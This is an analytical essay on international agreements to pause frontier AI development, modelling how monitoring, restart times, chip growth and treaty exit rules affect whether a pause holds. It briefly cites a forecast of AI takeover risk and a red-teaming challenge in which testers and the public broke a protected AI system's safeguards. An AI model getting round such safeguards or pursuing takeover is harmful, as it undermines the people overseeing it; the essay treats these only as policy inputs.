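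With equal restart times, the window at month d equals the catch-up time at month d + 2. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, so cooperation lasts until month 16.9.

| Leader's restart time | Follower's restart time | Cooperation fails after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Month 18.9 | Gan |
| 1 month | None | Month 14.8 | Gan |
| 2 months | None | Month 10.9 | Gan |
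| 1 month | 1 month | Month 17.9 | Approximation |
| 2 months | 2 months | Month 16.9 | Approximation |

An equal delay for the violator recovers about three-quarters of the lost time. The rest stays lost because more chips arrive while the violator restarts. If both countries needed six months to restart, cooperation would last until about month 13.

The benefit disappears if B, the follower, has declared a two-month delay but can use rented chips or a hidden site at once. A is then back to month 10.9 and doesn't know it. The approximation also leaves out A's chance to talk B out of restarting before B's machines are running, because Gan's violator can't change its mind once it has started.

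### Where the numbers come from

Gan chose the values for survival and control, the costs, the chances of catastrophe in the game and the cost of monitoring. Gan admits that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The follower's window for responding when the leader cheats would be a separate number, and Gan simply sets the leader's corresponding window at 12 months.

Some inputs to the physical side of the model come from the AI Futures Project. In August 2026 it judged that the United States led China by about four to eight months, and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. It also gave an example in which AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent risk of AI takeover at full speed. These are a forecasting group's judgements. Nobody has measured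 the 81 percent share for copying, which is the value that makes the model match them.

The date when cooperation fails depends much more on some inputs than on others. It would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of six, but only to month 19.1 if the 18-month period were doubled. If the leader expected to win 60 percent of control in a race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from pausing and more from cheating, and the pause would last less than three months. The claim that a growing stock of chips shortens the response window is therefore much better supported than any particular date.

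### When the rivals are close

A lead gives the leader time to respond to a secret restart, because the follower must first catch up. The follower catches up faster if it depends less on copying. If copying supplied 41 percent of its initial progress instead of 81 percent, a follower that restarted at the beginning of the pause would catch up in 7.6 months, and cooperation would fail after month 2.5. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and the two countries could never agree to a pause that required so much monitoring.

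When two countries have equal capability, neither has to catch up before it can pull ahead. If a lead of any size is decisive, a secret restart succeeds at once and monitoring cannot deter it. Gan therefore asks how large a lead a violator would need. The lead is measured here by the progress a country makes at full speed in the first months after it automates coding.

| Progress that makes a breakout decisive | Cooperation between equals fails after |
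|---|---|
| Any lead at all | Never possible |
| 6 months | Never possible |
| 9 months | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | Month 22.8 |

What counts as decisive also matters when the rivals are unequal. In the main example, Gan treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes it. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the planned 36-month pause ends, the follower does pass it. But the leader still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6, because a follower in front has nobody to copy and its own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace. If only finishing first mattered, this follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating, so the case for worrying about it rests on what it could do with a temporary lead.

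### Why fear can still end a workable pause

Even when the conditions for cooperation hold, Gan's game has a second equilibrium in which both countries race. If either country is convinced that the other is about to restart, its best choice is to restart too. Good monitoring makes it possible for both to comply, but it doesn't make either expect the other to. A false rumour in the third month could therefore end a pause that both countries would have preferred to keep.

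The same difficulty arises before a pause begins. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rivals whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Past a certain point, each would prefer to stop if the other did. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they never go beyond that point, because whoever stops first knows the other will see it and follow. If they find out only after a long delay, racing until disaster strikes can become self-enforcing, because when one stops, the other doesn't follow in time.

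Faster detection doesn't always help, because each side also loses less by waiting until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when trust is moderate, better detection can first destroy an arrangement in which both sides stop immediately, and restore it only when detection becomes very fast. When trust is low, both sides keep racing until disaster. An agreed shutdown day with inspectors at both sites, as in the example of A and B, would leave less room for waiting. Their model assumes that stopping is permanent, so it doesn't test whether either side would later restart.

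### Whether the threat to restart is believable

Everything so far assumes that A would restart after catching B. Under Gan's payoffs it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to A and waiting only 0.6. Restarting recovers a half share of control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, but adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 in risk to A's own survival.

The threat gets weaker as racing gets more dangerous. The game puts the risk of a race at 40 percent, but when Gan simulates the scenario behind the example, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk. With a 20 percent chance of surviving the race, A's share of control would be worth 0.4, which is less than the development costs. A would do better to stay paused and let B win. If B knows this, even perfect monitoring can't deter B from restarting in secret.

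Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. At the scenario's own risk levels, the threat becomes credible only after month 6.1, and the shrinking window ends cooperation at month 10.4. The pause is therefore supportable for only about four months, and the countries would somehow have to get through the first six. If the technology were much safer, with a 25 percent risk from full-speed development, the threat would be credible from the first day. But avoiding a race would be worth less, so cooperation would last only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

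Plan A relies on a harsher threat, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If one country caught the other cheating, it could cut off permission and destroy the other's data centres.

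Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out this threat. A country has to attack for the threat to work, but the fear of retaliation that stops countries from attacking in nuclear deterrence would hold it back. It would lose its own data centres in return and, later in the plan, most of its factories and robots. The violator might also have copied its models elsewhere before the attack.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the damage would be enormous. He argued that it should be, because if destroying a rival's chips did little damage, a country might do it over a tariff. He wants governments to use the threat only against something they fear more than the damage. He also conceded that a future US president might call the other countries' bluff if the danger looked real but not overwhelming.

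A threat to restart a paused data centre is much easier to carry out, because the responder gets its machines back instead of losing them. Companies with idle chips would probably press for a restart anyway. But restarting does nothing to stop the violator, and it adds a second dangerous project.

### What lengthens the clock

In Gan's example, if the price of monitoring halves, the countries can afford to monitor at twice the rate, and the critical window falls to 3.45 months. Cooperation then lasts until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, when too little time remains for a follower to catch up before the scheduled restart. If the price doubles, the critical window is 13.8 months. This is longer than the follower's catch-up time on the first day, so no pause is possible.

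Cheaper monitoring also makes up for slow restarts. At half the price, a leader that needed two months to restart could support the pause until month 25.4, longer than a leader that could restart instantly would support it at full price. On these figures, the parties might gain more by making inspections cheaper than by keeping their data centres ready to restart.

The countries can also agree to match each other's safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's baseline, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If it matched the leader during a 36-month pause, the chance of a catastrophe would fall by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game. That raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating slightly less tempting and gives both countries a little more to spend on monitoring.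 The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The benefit remains even if the extra inspections raise the price of monitoring by up to 27 percent.

A change of 0.1 in one payoff adds more than six months. This helps negotiators who can find small benefits to add to a treaty, but a small loss of enthusiasm on either side could remove as much time.

Protecting the leader's methods would also help. If the follower could copy only half as fast, it would need 14.9 months to catch up at the start instead of 12. Plan A's open research would have the opposite effect by making the methods easier to copy.

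### Freezing the number of chips

The window shrinks because compute keeps growing, so the countries could keep it from shrinking by not adding chips. Gan's proof that cooperation must eventually fail applies only if the follower's research capacity keeps growing. With zero growth and the other fitted values unchanged, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months, which stays the same for the whole pause. This is longer than 12 months because the follower's research no longer speeds up while the follower is catching up.

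A slower build-up would help too. According to Forethought, the world's compute grows by 0.1 to 0.3 powers of ten a year from 2034 to 2040 under Plan A. In the middle of that range, compute would double about every 18 months, and the same rough calculation would move the end of cooperation from 18.9 months to a little over five years. The match with the length of Plan A's five-year pause is a coincidence. That pause begins where Gan's 18-month period ends, when AI does research ten times as fast with the same chips.

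A freeze would have to cover new chips in warehouses as well as those in data centres, or a violator could install the stored chips during its restart. It would also have to allow replacements for broken chips, because otherwise the side with older machines would slowly lose its ability to respond.

Better training methods could shorten the follower's catch-up time even with a fixed number of chips. Suppose the follower found a way to do all its research with a tenth of the compute. In Gan's model, its own research would then run about three times as fast, the same effect as 20 months of growth in compute. With frozen chips, its catch-up time would fall from about 15 months to seven and a half, just above the critical window, and a second discovery of that size would remove the reason for the pause.

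How likely this is depends on whether researchers can find better methods without more chips. In a model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, progress in methods depends on investment in compute, so slower growth in compute also slows improvement in AI's abilities. If they are right, a freeze would be very effective. But their model assumes that AI cannot improve itself through software alone, and such self-improvement is what would most weaken a chip freeze.

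Forethought leans toward starting with a chip freeze because governments could later add chips, but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres already in use. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres, but he prefers growing compute because nobody can uninvent a training method. Extra chips would also let developers use a safer method even if it needed ten times the compute. His objection is weaker against a pause that also stops research on new methods, though somebody would have to enforce that ban.

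A freeze also prevents a build-up of unused computing power. Without one, if compute doubles every six months, a developer would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows that the developer would then pass through the remaining levels of AI faster than if it had never paused. It would spend less time at each dangerous level, but the overall risk could still rise if danger increases more than proportionally with speed.

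### Comparison with the nuclear conditions

Nuclear strategists wanted rivals to have similar rebuilding speeds. Equal restart times seem to help in an AI pause for the same reason, since they restore most of the time that a responder loses by delay. Equal capability has the opposite effect in Gan's model, because the responder then has no lead. The easiest pause to keep would therefore be between countries that restart equally fast but are some distance apart in capability. The country behind may not want to stay behind, particularly if it thinks the leader will use the pause to secure its position.

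Time also affects the two technologies differently. A disused bomb factory becomes slower to restart as its staff retire and forget how to make the parts, whereas a paused AI industry that keeps buying chips becomes faster to restart. With nuclear weapons, the parties would mainly have to worry that one side's rebuilding time had grown much longer than the other's. With AI, they would have to tighten the monitoring throughout the pause to maintain the original deterrent.

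A 1989 US government assessment of the START treaty, which Gan cites, separated three tasks in dealing with a violation: collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan's game includes the first and third tasks but not the second. Every finding is true and public, and the responder acts on it at once. If real governments argued over the evidence for a month, that would delay the response as much as adding a month to the responder's restart time, and the violator's own restart time wouldn't necessarily offset the delay.

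The game also assumes that a timely restart always works, whereas Schelling feared that the side ahead would use its lead to stop the other from finishing. Suppose that, half the time, B could disable A's data centre before A was running again. A violator caught in time would then average 2.1, halfway between a race and a full breakout, instead of 1.0. Inspectors would need a 64 percent chance of finding the breakout in time, double the earlier figure, and the critical window would rise to about 18 months. Even on the first day, the follower can catch up in 12 months, so with Gan's other numbers unchanged, the pause would never be worth starting.

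## Restarting after a violation or by agreement

A pause can end because one party breaks it or because the parties agree to switch their machines back on. A party that responds to a violation restarts late and in a hurry. Parties that restart by agreement can use their known restart times to choose dates so that no party falls behind, but they may switch on far more computing power than they switched off.

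### From the first alarm to a response

In the case where both sides needed 30 days to restart, A accepted the evidence on day 10, decided on day 15 and had its site running on day 45, 15 days after B. A can do little to shorten its own 30-day restart, so most of the time it saves has to come from the first 15 days.

The alarm is almost immediate if somebody is watching the instruments. A took nine days to turn it into evidence, because it asked B for an explanation, waited for inspectors to enter the building, and then argued with B over what they had found. Skipping the request for an explanation would save two days, but A would lose its best chance of learning early that a pump test had set off the meter.

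A's leaders then have to consult their intelligence agencies and any allies who have also paused, and they will probably want to speak to B's leaders directly. One person may make the final decision, but people who fear the consequences will ask that person to wait. Five days is fast for all this, so a government that wants to count on it should practise.

A can also start some of the work before deciding whether to restart. Suppose A needs ten of its 30 days to call back crews, fetch spare parts and test pumps, none of which breaks the pause. If A does these jobs while its inspectors are still trying to get into B's building, its site will be running on day 35, cutting B's head start from 15 days to five. But B's inspectors will see the crews arrive, which gives B real cause for alarm even if A's own alarm was false. The parties could reduce this danger by listing in advance which preparations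 either side may make after an alarm, and by requiring each side to announce them.

### What A can do on day 15

A matching restart gives A its own machines back, and A can cancel it. If B shuts down on day 25, A can stop the same day, and neither side will have done any forbidden computing. Whether a matching restart calms B depends on why B restarted. If B hoped to get ahead alone, it now knows it will have only 15 days to do so, and it may give up. If B restarted because it wrongly believed A was cheating, it will see A's crews at work and think it was right. A's instruments can't measure B's motives, so A needs to keep talking to B after giving the order. B also has to believe that A will go through with the restart. In Gan's model, B won't believe this if a race is so dangerous that A would rather lose than take part.

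A partial restart is more cautious. In the example of ten halls that share a cooling plant, A could start only the cooling plant. No chips would run, but one crew could then bring back all ten halls in 20 days instead of 26. If A started one hall as well, a tenth of its chips would be running on day 23, a week before B's. A would then be the first to do forbidden computing, and B could present its own restart as a response. Starting only the cooling plant is therefore safer, provided B knows that A means to stop there.

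Sanctions are less likely to start a race than restarting is, because A's machines stay off. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues begins with diplomacy and sanctions, then lets countries disrupt the forbidden work by other means. But B's machines will be running in another 15 days, and few sanctions hurt that quickly. Sanctions work better against slower violations. For example, a country that needs six months to refill an empty data centre can't do it if nobody will sell it chips.

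A could also disable B's capacity by withholding codes that its chips need, sabotaging a training run or bombing the building. This could remove B's head start entirely, but bombing might start a war and wouldn't affect copies of the weights that B has moved elsewhere. Withholding codes is much milder, but it probably wouldn't work against a site that was supposed to be shut down, since B could have restarted it only by bypassing the lock.

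Codes would be more useful where both countries have kept some chips in service. A could cut off B's chips until B let inspectors in. B would presumably do the same to A, and both would lose their AI services for a week, but neither would gain a lead. If A instead responded by restarting its own paused chips, both rivals would be left with their machines running.

### Evidence that leaders would rather not have

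How sure A needs to be that B has restarted depends on what A plans to do in response. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance in any month that B secretly restarts, and that A's alarm goes off in 90 percent of months with a restart and 1 percent of months without one. When the alarm goes off, the chance that B has restarted is only about 8 percent. If a second, independent alarm with the same error rates also goes off, the chance rises to about 89 percent.

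A should act if

p > C / (C + L)

where p is the chance that the violation is real, C is the harm done by acting on a false alarm, and L is the harm done by ignoring a real restart. If wrongly bombing B's site would be nine times as bad as ignoring a real restart, A has to be 90 percent sure before it bombs. If an unnecessary matching restart would be only a third as bad as ignoring a real one, 25 percent is enough. On these figures, one alarm justifies questions and an inspection. Two alarms justify a matching restart but, narrowly, not an attack.

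If an agreement offers only one, very severe response, governments are more likely to ignore warnings, as the weapons inspector David Kay feared. Officials need to be nearly certain of a violation before they respond that way, and they can always ask for one more inspection. Milder responses need less proof, so leaders have less reason to ignore warnings.

A critic of Plan A argued in July 2026 that it has no answer to this problem. Instruments can detect an odd reading, but someone must decide whether it is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project, and no treaty can force an official to report an embarrassing result. The critic pointed out that in the plan's own list of possible failures, the monitoring mostly works, but regulators defer to companies and leaders approve safety arguments they want to believe. The critic proposed a public standard of conduct for leaders, which would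 include telling the truth even when it hurts them. It is hard to see how anyone would hold a president to that standard during a crisis.

Publishing the evidence seems more promising, because a government can't quietly drop a finding that everybody has seen. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that auditors who visit once a month might miss things or be persuaded by the staff, and that a company would know it had a month before they came back. He would have data centres publish records of their research as it happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments could read them too. Publishing would be much easier at a dark site, where the records are a few meter readings, than at a working one full of commercial secrets.

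Another critic, in an exchange with the AI Futures Project, thought the evidence itself would be too vague. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, and each side knows that the other has radar. For a dangerous AI project, the evidence might instead be the judgment of a panel of experts, who are notorious for disagreeing.

In one such case in the plan, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI learn new skills while in use. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, and the dispute reaches the two presidents. They "bargain and threaten" and "yell at each other" before Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

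The critic complained that the plan has detailed arrangements for destroying data centres but hardly any for settling a disagreement before that point. He thought governments would hesitate to sign a deal that could lead to repeated crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He also doubted that anyone could devise a suitable procedure for settling disagreements, since one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still preferred a loose one, but would welcome a better idea.

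A full shutdown avoids some of this, because it is much harder to dispute whether a building is drawing ten megawatts than whether a research result is dangerous. The parties could also attach consequences to refusing access, which is easy to establish. For instance, if B hasn't let inspectors in by the fourth day after an alarm, A could begin its listed preparations without proving anything about B's intentions.

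### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A's threat of mutual compute destruction depends on putting each country's new data centres within the other's reach. If the deal collapses, Kokotajlo wants the chips built since the signing to be destroyed, so that each side is left with roughly the compute it had at the signing.

Kokotajlo chose third countries to limit the killing. China could hardly fire missiles at data centres in northern Virginia without risking a world war. If the American data centres were in Mongolia, China could send troops to seize them. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips first to keep them out of Chinese hands. The codes would serve the same purpose remotely. He would use both methods because somebody might hack the codes, while troops are blunt but hard to fool.

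The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 also relied on location, but it would have put nuclear plants on each power's own soil, leaving every power able to make bombs if the agreement broke down. Plan A puts each country's machines where the other can reach them, so a breakdown would leave every country with fewer chips.

The arrangement should deter a large, open violation that uses the new data centres. It is less useful against smaller violations, because no country would wreck two economies over them. Kokotajlo expects countries to respond to those with tariffs, export controls or a withdrawn invitation to the Olympics. Forethought thinks the arrangement may also be too slow for the largest violations. By the later years of the plan, a runaway acceleration of AI research could be over within days, and the violator might use those days to fly in troops to defend its data centres.

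More than two strong parties would complicate matters. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach, the United States could no longer stop Europe without China's help.

Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically once they detected a violation. This would overcome Kay's problem, since politicians could not ignore the violation. But it would also remove the people who might notice a false alarm, and when violations are rare, most single alarms will be false.

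The arrangement also puts the economy at risk in disputes that have nothing to do with AI. The critic who wanted better procedures imagined a China that depended less on chips than the United States did and might destroy both countries' data centres because it would suffer less. By Forethought's figures, though, doing so would leave China much further behind in AI. Each country would also hold some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal. By 2040 the United States would have about twice as much computing power as China, but ten times as much if both lost everything within the other's reach.

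Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of states with their own interests, and that making things easy to destroy doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader, Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially because Canada is a soft target. Kokotajlo replies that other countries would volunteer. Mongolia has no AI industry, and it could ask for money, part ownership and a view of what the machines were doing in return for hosting them. It would also gain the power to destroy them, so the two main parties would have another government to worry about.

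Exposed sites are also a poor fit for a pause with known restart times, which relies on both sides being able to restart.

### The jump when a pause ends

During a pause, chips can accumulate and training methods can improve, and the two effects multiply. At the growth rate in Gan's example, the number of chips would grow 16-fold in two years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year, or ninefold over two years. Together, these would make training 144 times faster, so a model that would have taken 90 days to train before the pause would take 15 hours after it. If limits on research slowed the improvement in methods to a tenth of its usual speed, training would be about 20 times faster and would take four and a half days.

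People argued about this jump in 2023, when an open letter asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Opponents said chips and ideas would keep accumulating, so the labs would advance in one jump afterwards instead of in steps that safety researchers could study. Supporters replied that a pause could limit chips too, and that companies would buy fewer chips if they weren't allowed to train on them. At the rates above, the jump after six months would have been a factor of only about three and a half.

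The objection is more serious now that proposals discuss pauses and slowdowns lasting years. Forethought worries about how many projects could make the jump, as well as how fast it would be. As more companies and countries collected enough chips and methods, more of them could set off a runaway acceleration.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the pause. Forethought reasons that if disaster was 99 percent likely anyway, a faster acceleration can't make things much worse. If the risk was 10 percent, because a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual, the pause could create the acceleration it was supposed to prevent.

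A freeze on new chips would remove much of the jump at restart. Chips take a long time to make, as Kokotajlo points out, so if the deal broke down, countries that had been improving only their software couldn't quickly add the hardware. In an agreed restart, the parties can also leave most of the extra chips off at first.

### Deciding when to restart

Finke looked at eight treaties on arms and the environment and found that none specifies what would have to be true for the whole treaty to end. They mostly say how a single country may leave. He separates conditions that end an agreement from those that only raise its limits, and grades both on four criteria, which he ranks by importance: a condition should track the real danger, leave states enough freedom, be easy to verify and have worked before. These are his grades for five of the conditions.

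| Condition | Tracks the danger | Leaves states free | Easy to verify | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |

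A fixed date makes it easy for everyone to restart together, since each party can subtract its own restart time from the date to work out when to begin. But the date arrives whether or not anybody has made AI safer. Finke also expects that developers who thought the parties wouldn't renew the agreement would spend the last months preparing to race.

Safety conditions for a restart address the danger directly, if someone can write them. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded, but no tester succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A country that had cited the first result as proof of safety would have been proved wrong within a week of the public challenge opening. Requiring a period without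 incidents is easier to measure, but a party that wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident itself. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025, more than half of them caused by malicious actors.

The same difficulty affects the initial decision to slow down. The Institute for Progress suggests identifying dangerous kinds of automated AI research and setting thresholds for them, beyond which companies would move chips and staff to safety work or to serving customers. It hopes that people who disagree about how fast AI will progress could still agree on a threshold, because those who expect slow progress also expect never to reach it. Thresholds for restarting lack this advantage, since everyone expects to want to restart eventually.

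Limits that rise in stages let the parties learn as they go. In Astral Codex Ten's account, Plan A's shared ceiling applies to AI ability, which is what people fear. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure ability, but a fixed number of chips can do more every year as methods improve.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He borrows the idea from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what to restrict, but his limits would apply from the first day. This is a sensible way to start without settling everything, but a country that wants to restart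 need only drag out the talks and refuse an extension. Five years is also more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, so the parties would need cheaper monitoring or fewer new chips to get that far.

MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, would continue by default. Scher and colleagues intend it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades, and they doubt that five years would be enough. Conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in making AI systems safe, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Governments could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

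Some supporters of Plan A object that this isn't really an exit plan, because the draft's limits would also slow safety research on capable models, and the conditions for leaving might therefore take a very long time to meet. The draft's defenders reply that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules once researchers produce convincing evidence of safety, and that more detail now would be guesswork. They are probably right about the guesswork. But under the draft, the United States and China decide by consensus, so either could keep the limits in place for reasons unrelated to safety. The country that was behind when the pause began might have different reasons from the one that was ahead.

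### Leaving early

Many treaties let a country leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, usually after a period of notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and left in 2003, although many countries still don't accept that it has left. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, notice from one country ended the treaty for all of them two years later, and Japan gave that notice.

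Finke proposes that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build the data centres. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. If no outside country could build frontier AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders facing a similar dilemma, weighing the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

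The pause rules must also specify what a departing country may do during the notice period. If B's seals stay on for the full four months and its restart then takes 30 days, its machines will be running about 150 days after it gives notice. A can plan to be ready on the same day, so leaving openly gives B no head start, whereas the secret restart in the earlier case gives it 15 days. B's leaders will leave openly only if they expect the consequences of getting caught to outweigh the 15-day head start.

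Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a country that is at war when its withdrawal notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. A similar rule in a pause agreement would block withdrawal when a rush to restart would be most dangerous. However, a country at war might not obey the rule, and no state with nuclear weapons has signed that treaty.

### A staged restart for two unequal countries

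Suppose country C has 100,000 chips and needs 30 days to restart any part of them, while country D has 40,000 of the same chips and needs 60 days. They agree to restart their chips in four stages, with each country running the same share of its chips at each stage.

| Stage | Share of chips | C's chips | D's chips | C's chip-hours in 90 days | D's chip-hours in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
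| 1 | 10% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 21.6 million | 8.6 million |
| 2 | 30% | 30,000 | 12,000 | 64.8 million | 25.9 million |
| 3 | 60% | 60,000 | 24,000 | 129.6 million | 51.8 million |
| 4 | 100% | 100,000 | 40,000 | 216 million | 86.4 million |

D starts work 60 days before each stage opens and C starts 30 days before, so both finish on the same day. D's earlier start shouldn't alarm C, because D is never closer to running its chips than C is.

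Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours to train. If each country used all its running chips for a training run of that size from the first day, C would finish on day 103 and D on day 167. If they switched all their chips on at once, C would finish in 13 days and D in 32. Restarting in stages gives inspectors about three more months to see what C is doing, but it also lengthens C's lead over D from 19 days to 64.

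D might therefore ask for equal numbers of chips in the early stages, for instance 10,000 each and then 30,000 each. Both countries would then finish on day 103. But in the second stage C would leave 70 percent of its chips idle and D only 25 percent, so C would want something in return, such as a firm date for the later stages, when its larger stock would again give it an advantage.

These figures apply only if training methods did not improve during the pause. If the methods became nine times as efficient, C could train the same model in the first two weeks of the first stage. To keep that stage as limited as intended, the countries would have to begin with about 1 percent of their chips instead of 10 percent.

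The chips still waiting to restart create a separate problem. C could secretly restart its other 90,000 chips in 30 days, while D needs 60, so C would get the same 45-day head start as the faster side in the earlier cases. Before the first stage, C should therefore make its waiting chips as slow to restart as D's, for example by removing their network links. This would cut the head start to 15 days, and the countries could check the new restart time with a trial.

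At the end of each stage, both governments have to approve the next one. If inspectors find a problem, the operators can stop the newly running chips within minutes, but any model they trained during the stage will still exist. The countries could keep those models under a joint lock until the review is over, and inspectors could track the weights from the first day of the stage.
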